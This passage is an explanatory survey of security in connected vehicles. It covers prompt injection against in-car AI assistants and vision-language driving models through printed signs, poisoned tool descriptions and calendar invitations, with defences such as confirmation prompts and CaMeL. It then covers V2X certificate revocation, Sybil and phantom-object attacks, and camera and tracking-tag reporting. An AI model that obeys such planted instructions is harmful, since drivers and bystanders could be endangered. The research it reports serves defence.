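An assistant that can influence a car's steering is more dangerous than one that can only misuse the climate control. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) examines a design in which a car's AI influences how it drives. A Personal Agent talks with the driver and turns requests into general goals, such as arriving by six. A Driving Strategy Agent turns those goals into proposals, such as a lane change, but cannot directly operate the brakes or steering. Fixed rules, with no AI, then check each proposal against traffic law, the shape of the road, the distance to other vehicles and limits on acceleration.

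This arrangement should stop a planted instruction from causing an illegal swerve. It offers less protection against maneuvers that are safe but unwanted. If an attacker changes the destination, every turn on the way can satisfy the rules. An instruction to pull over and stop could also satisfy them while effectively disabling the car. Eslami and Yu did not attack a real vehicle, so it is unknown how well such a design would resist an attack on one.

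Planted instructions can also come in through the camera. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues steered research systems with printed signs. The systems used vision-language models, which take in both images and text and can read words in a scene. One system, DriveLM, has its model answer a series of questions about the road before deciding what the car should do.

Holding up a sign was often not enough to mislead the model. In one test, a sign told the car to go ahead while people were crossing the road, and DriveLM correctly chose to stop. When the researchers changed the sign's colors but kept the wording, DriveLM chose to proceed. Their method therefore searches for an effective combination of words, color, font, size and position. Theסign must work across many images of a scene because an attacker cannot know exactly which image the camera will take. The attacker needs no access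 to the car's computers but must know the model's standing instructions and be able to query it beforehand.

The signs succeeded in up to 81.8 percent of attempts on DriveLM, 72.8 percent on a system that picks emergency landing sites for drones, and 95.5 percent on CloudTrack, which helps drones find objects from a description. In real-world tests on a small robotic vehicle, they succeeded at least 87 percent of the time. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English.

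In principle, one vehicle could carry such a sign and affect the vehicle behind it with no network connection between them, but the researchers did not test this. Their results also do not apply directly to cars on sale, most of which do not let a language model choose the maneuver, though that is changing. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto has used a vision-language model in its driver-assistance system since 2024, and the CHAI experiments do not show how such a system would respond.

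An attack can also start inside the software. In *FuncPoison*, Long and Li (2025) altered the descriptions that a driving system's models use to select tools. A misleading description can make a model select the attacker's tool, and the false result then passes to the models that plan the route. The attack succeeded more than 86 percent of the time on two research systems, even with some defences in place. The attacker first has to get into the software library, which is much harder than sending an invitation. Still, screening emails and messages is not enough if the assistant's own software can contain planted text.

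| Study | What the researchers attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nassi and colleagues | Google assistants in public use | Operated windows, a boiler and lights. Google has since added defences |
| Burbano and colleagues | Research systems and a small robotic vehicle | Up to 95.5 percent success in simulation, at least 87 percent on the vehicle |
| Long and Li | Two research driving systems | More than 86 percent success |
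| Stappen and colleagues | No system (threat model) | Possible attacks on car assistants |
| Eslami and Yu | No system (threat model) | Possible attacks on cars with AI agents |

None of these studies made the assistant in a production car operate another device. The Gemini attack comes closest, because Google is bringing Gemini to cars and has promised to connect the car version to Calendar and Google Home. Whether the attack would work in a car depends on which tools that version gets and how well Google's newer defences work.

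### Limiting what an assistant can do

Giving an assistant fewer tools is the simplest protection. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre relays a warning from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, about "excessive agency", or giving a model too much ability to use other systems. An owner who never opens windows by voice can disconnect them from the assistant and lose nothing. But few owners will go through the settings, and Nassi and colleagues argue that makers should not rely on them to do so.

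Makers can also require the user to confirm physical actions. This would have stopped the window from opening unnoticed, and it also catches the assistant's ordinary mistakes, which are common. On CAR-bench, a test of car assistants, even leading models handled fewer than half of the ambiguous requests consistently, according to Stappen and colleagues.

The drawback of asking for confirmation is that people get used to saying yes. Suppose a household gives its assistant 20 commands a day and receives one malicious invitation a year. If every command needs confirmation, the household approves about 7,300 genuine requests for each malicious one it receives. If only commands for locks, windows and garage doors need confirmation, and there are perhaps two of those a day, the number falls to 730. Requiring confirmation only for dangerous actions is less annoying and probably safer.

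Drivers are less able than people at home to judge such a request. Stappen and colleagues warn that a busy driver may confirm something they would otherwise question, and cite research in which a voice interaction slowed drivers' attention for up to 27 seconds afterward. A car could hold non-urgent requests until it is parked. The confirmation prompt should also come from ordinary software and name the exact action, because planted text can influence any wording the model produces. The system must not treat a general "thank you" as consent.

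A more thorough defence keeps untrusted text away from tool calls. One model receives only the user's request and decides which tools to use. A second model reads the emails and invitations but has no tools, and it can return only a particular kind of answer, such as a date. An instruction in an invitation may still affect the second model's answer, but at worst the date will be wrong.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system along these lines called CaMeL. It completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 percent for the same kind of assistant without the protection. Some of the loss is hard to avoid, because some reasonable requests, such as "Do what my wife asks in her email," require the assistant to take instructions from a message.

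Nassi and colleagues suggest comparing two runs of a request, one with the outside text and one without it. If only the run with the outside text would open a window, the assistant asks the user before opening it. This needs roughly twice the computing, and it raises false alarms whenever a message legitimately affects what the assistant does, as when a delivery notice should prompt it to unlock the porch.

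A fixed list of permitted actions limits the damage when these defences fail. Cars with Google built-in run a version of Android that gives apps access to the car through named properties, such as cabin temperature, each with its own permission. An assistant with permission only for the temperature cannot send a command to the brakes. Makers can shorten the list while the assistant is handling a stranger's message. However, someone must decide in advance when each new function is safe, which removes some of the flexibility that makes language models attractive.

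A separate module can then carry out the vehicle commands. The assistant sends it a request, such as setting the cabin to 21 degrees, and the module checks the value, the car's speed and other relevant conditions before passing a command through the gateway. Because the module contains no language model, planted text cannot change how it applies its rules. However, carmakers have to write and test rules for every function, and the module receives no information about where a request originated. It can block a request to open a door at highway speed, but in a parking lot it can't distinguish a request from the driver from one caused by text planted in an invitation.

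Checking one action at a time also misses harm that builds up over several. An owner might ask an assistant to do any one of the following: read the calendar, look up when the family is away, or open a window. *A2ABreak* mentions a proposal by Lotfi and colleagues to judge the whole sequence of an assistant's actions instead. That could catch a harmful combination, but the checker would need to keep a record of the assistant's actions in the house and the car, which would be more private information to protect.

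## How vehicles verify and report one another by radio

Two cars can also affect each other without a server, home network or assistant between them. A car with a V2X radio broadcasts short safety messages to everything within a few hundred meters, so a driver can be warned about a car hidden behind a truck. The receiving car usually has not encountered the sender before and has a fraction of a second to decide whether to trust it.

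V2X is also the only connection through which one vehicle can formally report another. It does this by sending a signed accusation, which can cause the accused vehicle to lose its credentials.

### What a safety message contains

In North America, the main message is the Basic Safety Message. It contains the vehicle's position, speed, heading and brake status, and each equipped vehicle broadcasts it ten times a second, according to Medam's *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026). European vehicles send a similar Cooperative Awareness Message, at most ten times a second. They send a separate warning message only after an event such as a crash or breakdown. Roadside equipment can also broadcast, for example to tell cars when a traffic light will change.

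The sender signs each message with a private key and identifies a certificate that contains the matching public key. The formats come from IEEE 1609.2 in North America and ETSI TS 103 097 in Europe. *Zero Trust-based Decentralized Identity Management System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yousseef, Satam and colleagues, 2025) describes these standards as the basis of today's vehicle credentials.

The receiving car checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate, that the signature matches the message and that the message is recent. It therefore rejects messages from an outsider who has a radio but no certificate, as well as a replayed recording of yesterday's emergency braking message. These checks don't establish that the content is true, because a car with a faulty satellite receiver can send a wrong position with a valid signature.

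Nobody seems to have a reliable worldwide count of the vehicles that send or receive such messages in 2026. Volkswagen made the radio standard in Europe with the Golf it launched in late 2019, so Europe alone probably has more than a million equipped cars. The US government proposed in January 2017 to require vehicle-to-vehicle messages in light vehicles (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, 2018). It withdrew the proposal in 2023, and few American cars have the radio.

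Few of the world's vehicles have V2X radios, which limits what those vehicles can report. If one car in 50 has a radio, only about one encounter in 2,500 is between two cars that can exchange messages. Even fewer encounters include a third equipped car that could confirm what happened.

### Certificates that do not name the vehicle

A car that always signed its messages with the same certificate would be easy to follow. Anyone with receivers at enough intersections could record where the certificate appeared, then guess the owner from where the car was parked overnight.

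Cars therefore sign with pseudonym certificates, short-lived credentials that don't name the vehicle, and switch between them. In the US design, a car typically has a different set of 20 certificates valid each week, or 3,120 over three years. Yousseef and colleagues point out that a car's messages are easier to link if it switches infrequently, but that frequent switching strains certificate storage and distribution. *Privacy by Design Aspects of C-V2X* (2020), from 5GAA, an association of carmakers and telecommunications companies, lists some tracking risks that pseudonyms don't resolve.

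Whoever issues the certificates could record which car received each one. Brecht and colleagues present the Security Credential Management System (SCMS), which prevents this by dividing the work of issuing certificates among several authorities.

| Authority | Information it has | Information it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Which enrolled vehicle is requesting certificates | The finished certificates, which pass through it encrypted |
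| Pseudonym certificate authority | The content of each certificate | Which vehicle requested it |
| Two linkage authorities | Half each of the numbers that tie a vehicle's certificates together | The other half, and the vehicle's identity |
| Misbehaviour authority | The reports, and the pseudonyms they accuse | The vehicle's long-term identity |

The registration authority also mixes requests from many cars before passing them on, so the authority that produces the certificates can't tell which ones belong to the same car. Several of these organizations would have to combine their records to identify the car that sent a message. The protection therefore depends on the organizations being independent. If one company ran all of them, its staff could identify the car, and a court might order them to.

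### How one list entry revokes all of a car's certificates

Pseudonyms make revocation harder. A misbehaving car may hold thousands of certificates designed to have nothing visible in common, and a list of them all would be far too long to send to every vehicle. The SCMS avoids listing every certificate by including a number called a linkage value in each one.

1. Each of the two linkage authorities chooses a secret starting number, called a seed, for the car.
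2. For each new week, it computes the next seed from the previous one with a hash function, which is easy to compute forwards but practically impossible to reverse.
3. From the week's seed, it computes a different value for each of the car's 20 certificates.
4. The pseudonym certificate authority combines the two authorities' values and puts the result in the certificate.

The combination uses an operation called XOR, written ⊕. It compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. An authority that holds only 1011 can't predict the result, because the other number could be anything. With *A* and *B* for the two authorities' values, *i* for the week and *j* for the certificate's number within it:

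linkage value (i, j) = A(i, j) ⊕ B(i, j)

To revoke the car, the misbehaviour authority publishes both of its current seeds as one entry on a revocation list. Every other vehicle can then compute the car's 20 linkage values for the current week and each week after, and reject any message whose certificate contains one of them. If the list has 10,000 revoked cars, each vehicle must compute 200,000 values a week, which a modern processor can do easily.

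Anyone with the list can use the entry to recognize the car's future certificates, so a revoked car that keeps transmitting can be followed by radio. Brecht and colleagues explain that the entry doesn't expose the messages the car sent in earlier weeks, because nobody can run the hash function backwards. Cryptographers have proposed using such tracking deliberately for a limited time, for example to find a stolen car or a kidnapping victim. The car would need no new software for this, because it already broadcasts its position.

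*Privacy-Preserving Certificate Linkage/Revocation in VANETs Without Linkage Authorities* describes two weaknesses in the revocation process that allow birthday attacks. These attacks work because a match somewhere among many values is much more likely than a match with one particular value. The paper presents fixes for both weaknesses and a design that removes the linkage authorities. That design would cost less and leave an attacker fewer organizations to break into.

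Europe relies more on letting certificates expire. Under the EU's certificate policy, the authorities stop giving a misbehaving car new pseudonym certificates and wait for its existing ones to run out. Other cars therefore don't need a list of revoked certificates, but they may continue to accept the misbehaving car's messages for weeks or even months.

### From an implausible message to a revoked certificate

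Suppose a car receives a message that places another vehicle 300 meters ahead, then a tenth of a second later receives one that places it 400 meters ahead. The vehicle would have to be traveling at 3,600 kilometers per hour. A simple plausibility check catches this without AI. Other checks look for two vehicles in the same spot, or compare a reported position with what the receiving car's own camera and radar detect. The sensor comparison involves vehicle AI, because a perception model has to determine whether the road at that spot is empty.

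The car can ignore the message at once and can also prepare a misbehaviour report. The European standard for these reports is TS 103 759, most recently published as ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026). Vehicles and roadside stations use it to report what they detect locally to a central misbehaviour authority. The American counterpart, SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024), defines a general report format. ETSI's format incorporates part of the American one, which should make it easier for one authority to handle both.

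A report states which check failed and includes the suspicious messages with their original signatures. The reporting car signs the whole report and encrypts it for the authority. The report identifies the accused vehicle only by a pseudonym.

The signed messages are the most valuable part of the accuser's report, because the accuser doesn't have the other car's private key and so can't have forged them. The authority can repeat the calculation and confirm that the accused car signed two positions 100 meters apart within a tenth of a second.

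The misbehaviour authority then decides whether the evidence justifies revocation. Brecht and colleagues describe how the authorities find the rest of a revoked car's certificates without identifying its owner. The pseudonym certificate authority looks up the request behind the accused certificate and returns a hash of it. The misbehaviour authority forwards this hash to the registration authority, which blocks the car from obtaining new certificates and reveals which linkage authorities were involved, but not which car it is. The linkage authorities then supply the car's two seeds, which the misbehaviour authority adds to the revocation list.

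A car whose certificates have been revoked can still drive, because the revocation list affects only whether other vehicles accept its messages and has no connection to its engine, brakes or immobilizer. Stopping the car would take a separate mechanism, such as a remote stop command from its maker. The car can also keep receiving V2X warnings, since safety messages are signed but not encrypted. Other cars can still detect it with cameras and radar.

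Revocation affects some vehicles more than others. An ambulance may use V2X to signal automated cars to make way, so revoking its credentials could delay it. The trucks in a platoon, a closely spaced convoy, brake and accelerate according to messages from the lead truck, so revoking that truck's credentials should break up the convoy.

### Making a vehicle accuse an honest one

False accusations are hardest to fabricate when the proof must come from the accused car's own messages. If a compromised car accuses a neighbor of jumping 100 meters, the authority can see that the neighbor's signed positions contain no such jump. But if the accusation is that the neighbor broadcast a position where the accusing car's radar found nothing, the authority has only the accusing car's report of the radar reading, which an attacker who controls that car can make up.

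False reports can come from faulty equipment as well as from attackers. A car with a badly aligned sensor may report every neighboring car because their messages conflict with what it detects.

An attacker can also get an honest vehicle reported by interfering with that vehicle rather than with the ones that report it. Medam describes how counterfeit satellite signals make a vehicle compute a false position, which it then broadcasts. The vehicle signs this position with its own key, so the evidence against it is genuine, and the nearby vehicles that report it are working as designed.

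To guard against a single bad accuser, an authority could require several reports before it revokes a car. Suppose it requires ten and treats each pseudonym as a different car. An attacker with one car and 20 valid pseudonyms can then sign ten reports under ten of them and get an honest neighbor revoked without anyone's help. Even if the authority counted each pseudonym only once a week, the attacker could remove two cars a week. This is a Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as many. Medam cites experiments showing that Sybil attacks are feasible over real vehicle radio channels.

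The attack fails if the authority can tell that the ten pseudonyms belong to one car, because it then counts the ten reports as one. The attacker would then need ten cars. In the SCMS, the linkage authorities have the information to link the pseudonyms, but using it would take a little privacy from drivers with every report their cars send, including the accurate ones. Each report includes the reporting car's location, so an authority that links a car's reports also learns part of its route.

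### Why a good detector accuses mostly honest cars

When misbehaviour is rare, false accusations can outnumber correct ones even if no attacker is making them. Suppose 100 of 10 million connected vehicles send false data, and a detector flags 99 percent of those vehicles and 0.1 percent of the rest. It would flag 99 vehicles that send false data and about 10,000 that don't, so only about 1 percent of flagged vehicles would be sending false data.

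| False alarm rate | Honest cars flagged | Guilty cars flagged | Chance that a flagged car is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 10,000 | 99 | 1 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 1,000 | 99 | 9 percent |
| 0.001 percent | 100 | 99 | 50 percent |

Better detection would barely help, since only one guilty car goes undetected. Requiring a second flag would help much more. If the two flags were independent, only about 10 honest cars and 98 guilty ones would get both, so about nine in ten accused cars would be guilty.

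False alarms are often not independent. A car with a loose antenna, or one that drives through the same tunnel every morning, will keep sending inaccurate positions and keep being flagged. It is unclear whether an authority should revoke such a car's certificates, because its messages are dangerous but not deliberately false. The authority could revoke them and invite the owner to a workshop, treating revocation as maintenance rather than punishment.

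### Letting cars vote

In *CATS*, Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2025) propose a voting system for cars that share what their sensors detect. Each car compares a neighbor's data with its own. It votes for the neighbor if the data match, votes against it if they conflict, and abstains if it can't see the place in question.

Cars sign their votes about other cars with their long-term identities, which stops one car from voting under 20 pseudonyms. Each vote must include a fresh message from the car it concerns, so an attacker can't vote against cars it has never been near. A central authority processes the votes and classifies each car as trusted, untrusted or banned. Other cars use data from trusted cars, check data from untrusted cars but don't otherwise use it, and receive nothing from banned cars, because the authority revokes their certificates.

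A car can lose enough reputation to become untrusted almost immediately, but a ban takes longer. The authority divides time into windows, which lasted 20 seconds in the experiments. It gives a car a yellow flag for a negative vote in one window, and bans the car if it gets another negative vote in a later window before the flag expires.

Each car can cast only one negative vote in total within a set period. An attacker therefore needs two cars to ban one honest car, and must then wait much longer than a first ban lasts before using either again, so the victim returns before those two cars can vote again. This makes large attacks expensive for someone who has to buy the cars. The limit offers less protection if one software flaw gives an attacker control of many cars. With 1,000 compromised cars in the right places, the attacker could ban 500 honest ones in each period.

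Asavisanu and colleagues tested CATS on simulated rush-hour traffic in Berlin and Boston, with an average of more than 27,000 vehicles on the road at once. Some of the misbehaving cars had bad sensors and voted against everyone, while others alternated between sending true and false data. CATS banned a misbehaving car in less than 58 seconds on average. It let through about 230 times fewer bad messages than the next best system, but it also blocked about four times as many good ones.

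That trade looks better in absolute numbers. In one Boston test with 5 percent of cars misbehaving, CATS let through 0.05 percent of bad messages and dropped 0.7 percent of good ones. When 20 percent misbehaved, those figures rose to 0.27 and 2.8 percent. However, the simulation left out lost messages and radio congestion, and the design assumes that attackers can't extract a car's keys or corrupt the central authority.

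The system also lets owners of banned cars regain trust. Either they can wait out the ban, declare the car fit and rebuild its reputation through positive votes, or they can take it to an approved inspection station and regain full trust at once. An honest driver whose car lost a vote therefore has a remedy, though it may take an afternoon.

### Attackers who save their lies

An attacker can build a good reputation by reporting potholes truthfully for weeks, then hide a crash outside a school. *IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) presents a trust system designed for this case, which penalizes a lie about a serious event much more than a lie about a minor one.

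Each witness to an event keeps a trust score *T* between 0 and 1 for every car whose reports it can check. A correct report raises the score by a fraction α of the distance to 1, and a false one lowers it by a fraction β:

after a correct report: T → T + (1 − T) × α

after a false report: T → (1 − β) × T

A correct report about a minor event closes 3% of the gap between a car's score and 1 (α = 0.030), and a false one removes 5.4% of the score (β = 0.054). For a critical event, α is 0.135 and β is up to 0.668. A car with a score of 0.8 that lies once about a critical event can drop to 0.27, and then needs 43 correct reports about minor events to return to 0.8. The penalty is smaller if either car was far from the event, since that car may not have seen it clearly.

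The witnesses send their scores to a central authority. Attackers can lie at this stage too, by giving honest cars 0 and their accomplices 1, so the authority compares each witness's scores with the median from all witnesses. An honest witness disagrees with the others about the few cars it has caught lying, while a colluding witness disagrees about nearly every car. The authority gives less weight to witnesses that consistently deviate from the median.

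Abasıkeleş-Turgut ran 4,080 simulations, each with 150 vehicles on a grid of city streets. With up to a quarter of the vehicles attacking, the IPEK method wrongly revoked between 0.9 and 15.5 percent of honest cars, depending on the attack. One older method wrongly revoked 7.8 to 49.7 percent, and another 26.0 to 41.4 percent. When attackers lied about events but gave honest scores, IPEK wrongly revoked less than 1.4 percent of honest cars on average, even when 40 percent of vehicles attacked.

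Every method broke down once more than about a third of all vehicles were attackers that colluded and also falsified their scores. Attackers were then often the majority of an event's witnesses, so their lies set the median and made honest witnesses look dishonest. In the worst result, with 40 percent of cars attacking continuously, IPEK revoked every honest car and only 5 percent of the attackers.

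Only the vehicles near an event can judge it, so attackers can outnumber the honest vehicles there without controlling a third of all vehicles. On a quiet road with three equipped cars, two attackers are a majority.

Even 0.9 percent is far too high for everyday use. At that rate, a system covering the 10 million vehicles in the earlier example would revoke about 90,000 honest ones. This estimate is rough, because IPEK's simulations contained far more attackers than real traffic is likely to, but it shows how accurate a national system would need to be.

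### Machine-learning detectors

A learned model can look for patterns that simple plausibility checks miss. Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, trained one on VeReMi, a public dataset of simulated V2X messages in which the false ones are labeled. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good decisions. The penalty for missing a false message was larger than the penalty for wrongly flagging a genuine one. The model also used its earlier decisions, so it could accumulate evidence over several messages.

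They compared it with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a detector finds most of the false messages and most of the messages it flags are false. In the last two columns, a fifth of the data was missing at random.

| False data | Reinforcement learning | XGBoost | Reinforcement learning, 20 percent missing | XGBoost, 20 percent missing |
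|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same position every time | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position shifted by a fixed amount | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Correct data sent late | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

Reinforcement learning did better than XGBoost throughout on complete data. When data were missing at random, XGBoost was slightly ahead in two of the five tests, although Sedar and Kalalas conclude that reinforcement learning also wins consistently when data are missing. Reinforcement learning kept a clearer lead on most kinds of false data when the gaps followed a pattern, as they might when a building blocks the signal.

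The reinforcement-learning model was also easier to fool than XGBoost in one test, where the attacker hid false values in natural gaps in the data and made them resemble normal traffic. This fooled the reinforcement-learning model in 58 to 78 percent of attempts, even though its overall accuracy stayed around 90 percent. It fooled XGBoost in at most 35 percent of attempts, and in less than 1 percent under some conditions.

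In another test, the attacker replaced parts of complete data with misleading values. The reinforcement-learning model's score fell gradually to 0.93, but XGBoost's fell abruptly to 0.83 because it began to flag many honest messages. An attacker who can alter data on its way to such a detector may therefore be able to make it wrongly flag honest cars. Both attack tests covered only random speeds, so results might differ for other kinds of false data.

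### The delay before revocation

An attacker can do harm long before other cars receive a revocation list. CATS took an average of 58 seconds to ban a car, which is enough time for the car to send about 580 messages at ten a second. In IPEK's main test, revocation took an average of 251 seconds, or about 2,500 messages. That delay was partly deliberate, because IPEK revoked a car only after its trust stayed low for three rounds of 50 seconds. Acting after one round cut the delay to 137 seconds but raised the share of honest cars revoked from 7.8 to 21.4 percent.

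These times also assume that every car hears about the decision promptly. But cars may be out of coverage, and Yousseef and colleagues note that frequent list updates use a lot of bandwidth. They propose storing credentials on a blockchain, a shared record that several organizations maintain, so that a revocation spreads without a central authority. In their simulations, this added less than 0.06 seconds of delay. But on a highway with 300 vehicles per kilometer, it reduced the share of messages that arrived by up to 29 percent, a serious drawback for a system meant to deliver warnings.

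Medam instead tries to limit the damage while revocation is pending. Software in each car has 10 milliseconds to accept a message, drop it, hold it or pass it to a roadside computer. The roadside computer has up to 50 milliseconds to compare the message with what nearby vehicles detect. Cloud servers update the detection models later, when there is no time pressure. An attacker who switches to a fresh pseudonym before the revocation spreads may still be recognizable from the vehicle's impossible movements, although Medam acknowledges that the gap remains.

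The hardest case is an emergency warning that looks suspicious. Medam's roadside computer accepts it if at least one other vehicle confirms the hazard and drops it otherwise. This would stop a lone attacker, but on an empty road at night it would also discard a true warning from the only car that had detected a fallen tree. The proposal has not been simulated or road-tested, so nobody has measured how often that would happen.

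### False objects in shared perception

Basic safety messages describe the car that sends them. With shared perception, also known as cooperative or collective perception, cars exchange what their sensors detect around them. A car could then slow for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus because another car on the far side detects them.

A lie about a third party, such as a pedestrian, is harder to expose because the pedestrian has no certificate and sends no messages to compare it with. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection; Release 2* (2020) already included an attack model for these messages and a list of open problems.

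Asavisanu and colleagues staged a proof-of-concept attack at an intersection. A car driving straight ahead relies on shared data because a vehicle on its left blocks its view. Without breaking into that car, an attacker in another car sends it a properly signed message reporting a nonexistent car that appears to be running a red light. The approaching car would slow down or briefly stop to avoid it, which could hold up traffic or cause a rear-end collision.

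Comparing several cars' views can expose a phantom car. In the CATS simulations, up to 2.6 times as many bad messages got through without this comparison. But it requires another honest car that can see the same place, and shared perception is most useful where few cars can. If only the attacker's car can see around a corner, the receiving car may brake for the phantom and have to drive past before it can tell that nothing was there. Only then can it vote against the attacker or report it.

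A car could slow gently for an unconfirmed object and brake hard only when its own sensors detect something. This would lower the risk of a rear-end collision and give the car some time to react if the object is real. An attacker could still use phantom cars to slow traffic at an intersection, at least until enough other cars had reported the sender.

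## What a device's sensors can report about others

Many cars can film the car next to them, though few can send a signed misbehaviour report. The car or person being filmed needs no radio or certificate, and the recording may reach the owner, the maker, an insurer or the police. Most of this reporting is informal, and someone may later use it as an accusation even though it wasn't designed for that.

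### From a parked car to the police

Suppose a thief breaks into a van parked beside a Tesla. If the Tesla's owner has turned on Sentry Mode, the car's cameras stay on while it is parked. Software in the car looks for signs of a threat, such as someone touching the car, and saves a clip to a USB drive inside if it detects one. Up to this point, the only human decision was to turn on Sentry Mode.

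People decide what happens to the clip later. The owner can delete it, keep it or give it to the police. If the owner refuses or can't be found, the police can ask a judge for a warrant. The thief and any passers-by have no say at any stage.

In August 2024, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that Oakland police had sought warrants at least three times in a few months to tow Teslas that might have recorded a crime. One belonged to a Canadian tourist who had parked near the scene of a killing. The police had a tow truck ready, but the owner turned up and gave them the video. An owner who has done nothing wrong may therefore lose the use of a car for a while because of what its cameras recorded.

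Tesla's Sentry Mode records less than it used to. In 2023, after the Dutch data protection authority investigated the feature, Tesla announced changes, including a setting that makes the car start filming only when someone touches it.

Footage can also reach the maker. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had passed around private images from customers' cars between 2019 and 2022. Tesla had people label such images to train its driving models. Only owners could refuse to share data, even though the cameras also recorded people walking past.

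Privacy policies are mostly written for the owner. In *What Are Cars Collecting?*, Moore, Yamagishi and colleagues compared the US policies of 17 carmakers and found that the policies differ in how they treat passengers and drivers other than the main user. Pedestrians have even less opportunity than passengers to read a car's privacy policy.

### Robotaxis and doorbells

A robotaxi films the street throughout its trip, and the company that runs it holds the recordings. San Francisco police described self-driving cars as a possible source of leads in a 2022 training document. In 2023, Bloomberg found nine search warrants in San Francisco and Maricopa County, Arizona, for footage from Waymo and Cruise, then the two main robotaxi companies. Nine is a minimum because courts seal some warrants, and no complete count of such requests seems to exist.

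Waymo says it releases footage only in response to a valid legal request, such as a warrant or subpoena, and challenges requests that are too broad. In April 2025, Los Angeles police published video from a Waymo robotaxi showing a hit-and-run in which another car struck a pedestrian. The robotaxi was not involved in the crash.

Police also ask for doorbell video. Ring, Amazon's camera business, received more than 1,800 legal demands in 2020. In July 2022, it told a US senator that it had given police footage 11 times so far that year without the owner's consent or a warrant, in what it considered emergencies. In January 2024, Ring closed a tool that let police ask for video through its neighborhood app. It brought back a similar option in 2025 through Axon, which sells evidence software to police, and owners again choose whether to respond.

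Carmakers differ in the legal process they require before handing over location records. US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote in April 2024 that GM, Ford, Honda, Stellantis and Tesla required a warrant, while eight other carmakers would accept a subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's approval. One of the eight was Subaru, whose staff portal exposed a year of location history for each car. The Mozilla Foundation found in its 2023 review that Hyundai went further, promising in its policy to comply with "lawful requests, whether formal or informal."

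Police may not need to request data that is for sale. David Choffnes, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out in Northeastern Global News' *Automakers cleared in privacy lawsuit* (2023) that the FBI had bought location data from brokers, which avoids the constitutional limits on searches. Carmakers have supplied that market. GM shared location data from connected cars with unnamed companies for years, according to the Mozilla Foundation's summary of a letter from the two senators. In May 2026, AutoConnectedCar reported that GM would pay $12.75 million to settle a California case over the sale of driving and location data.

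### Ford's application and what already exists

In July 2024, the US patent office published an application from Ford for a car that detects when other vehicles are speeding. The car would measure a nearby vehicle's speed with its own sensors. If the vehicle was over the speed limit, the car would photograph it and send a report with the speed, location and images to a police car or a server. An officer could then decide whether to pursue the vehicle.

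In response to press coverage, Ford said the idea was meant for police vehicles and would automate something officers already do. The patent application does not show that Ford has built the system, since companies apply for patents on many ideas they never sell. No carmaker is known to offer private buyers a car that reports other drivers for speeding.

Other vehicles do report automatically, though for different offences. Some New York City buses have cameras and software that recognize cars blocking bus lanes or bus stops. The system records the license plate, time and place, and sends the evidence to the city's transportation department, whose staff review it before the owner is fined. In 2024, this process still produced about 3,800 mistaken tickets, hundreds of them for legally parked cars. The reviewers had apparently approved evidence that looked valid but relied on wrong information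 about where parking was allowed.

Digital Recognition Network, a US company, supplies plate-reading cameras to people who repossess cars for lenders. The cameras photograph every plate they pass, whether or not the owner is behind on a loan. WIRED reported in 2024 that the company had more than 15 billion plate sightings and was adding about 250 million a month. Its customers include insurers and lenders.

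Ford's idea therefore combines functions that are already in use. It mainly lacks an agreement to put them in ordinary cars and send the results to the police, so the obstacles are more legal and commercial than technical.

### Phones that report other people's tags

Phones already report the locations of other people's belongings on a much larger scale. In a finding network, a lost tag broadcasts a Bluetooth signal, and any participating phone nearby sends the tag's location to the company that runs the network. The tag needs no GPS or internet connection. *AirGuard* (2022) explains that accuracy depends mostly on how many phones take part. Apple's Find My network has nearly one billion devices, according to *Snatcher* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The network can also locate phones and laptops that are offline, according to *Symbolic verification of Apple's Find My location-tracking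 protocol* (2025).

Encryption keeps Apple from reading the locations. The tag and its owner's phone share a secret. The tag uses it to compute a series of public keys, and the phone uses it to compute the matching private keys. The tag broadcasts its current public key. A passing iPhone encrypts its own position with that key and uploads the result to Apple, filed under a hash of the key. The owner's phone computes the same hashes, downloads the reports filed under them and decrypts the positions with its private keys.

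When a phone reports a tag's location, the tag's owner learns only that some Apple device was near the tag, not whose it was. In a city, the device could belong to any of many people, but if the tag is at a remote house with one resident, the owner can guess that the device is the resident's.

Nobody approves an individual report, which makes these networks more automatic than any of the cameras.

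| Device | What starts a record | Who decides whether to pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| Parked Tesla | A possible threat nearby | The owner, or a judge |
| Waymo robotaxi | Driving | Waymo, usually after a legal request |
| New York bus | A car that seems to block a lane or stop | City staff, who review each case |
| iPhone near a tag | The tag's broadcast | Nobody, once the phone's owner has left the feature on |

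A stalker can hide a tracking tag in someone's bag or car and have strangers' phones report where the victim goes. Since May 2024, iPhones and Android phones have both warned their users when an unknown compatible tag seems to be traveling with them. The victim can then make the tag play a sound.

To warn someone that a hidden tag is following them, a phone must recognize the same tag again an hour later. Frequent changes to a tag's Bluetooth address protect its owner from being followed, but they also prevent this recognition. Apple's tags therefore change address much less often when they are away from their owner. This can also help thieves. Using ordinary Android phones, Ren and colleagues found lost Apple devices that a thief might want. They relied on the slow address changes, unencrypted broadcasts and the sound, which anyone nearby can trigger. Making lost tags harder for thieves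 to find would probably make hidden ones harder for victims to find.

### How nRootTag made other devices trackable

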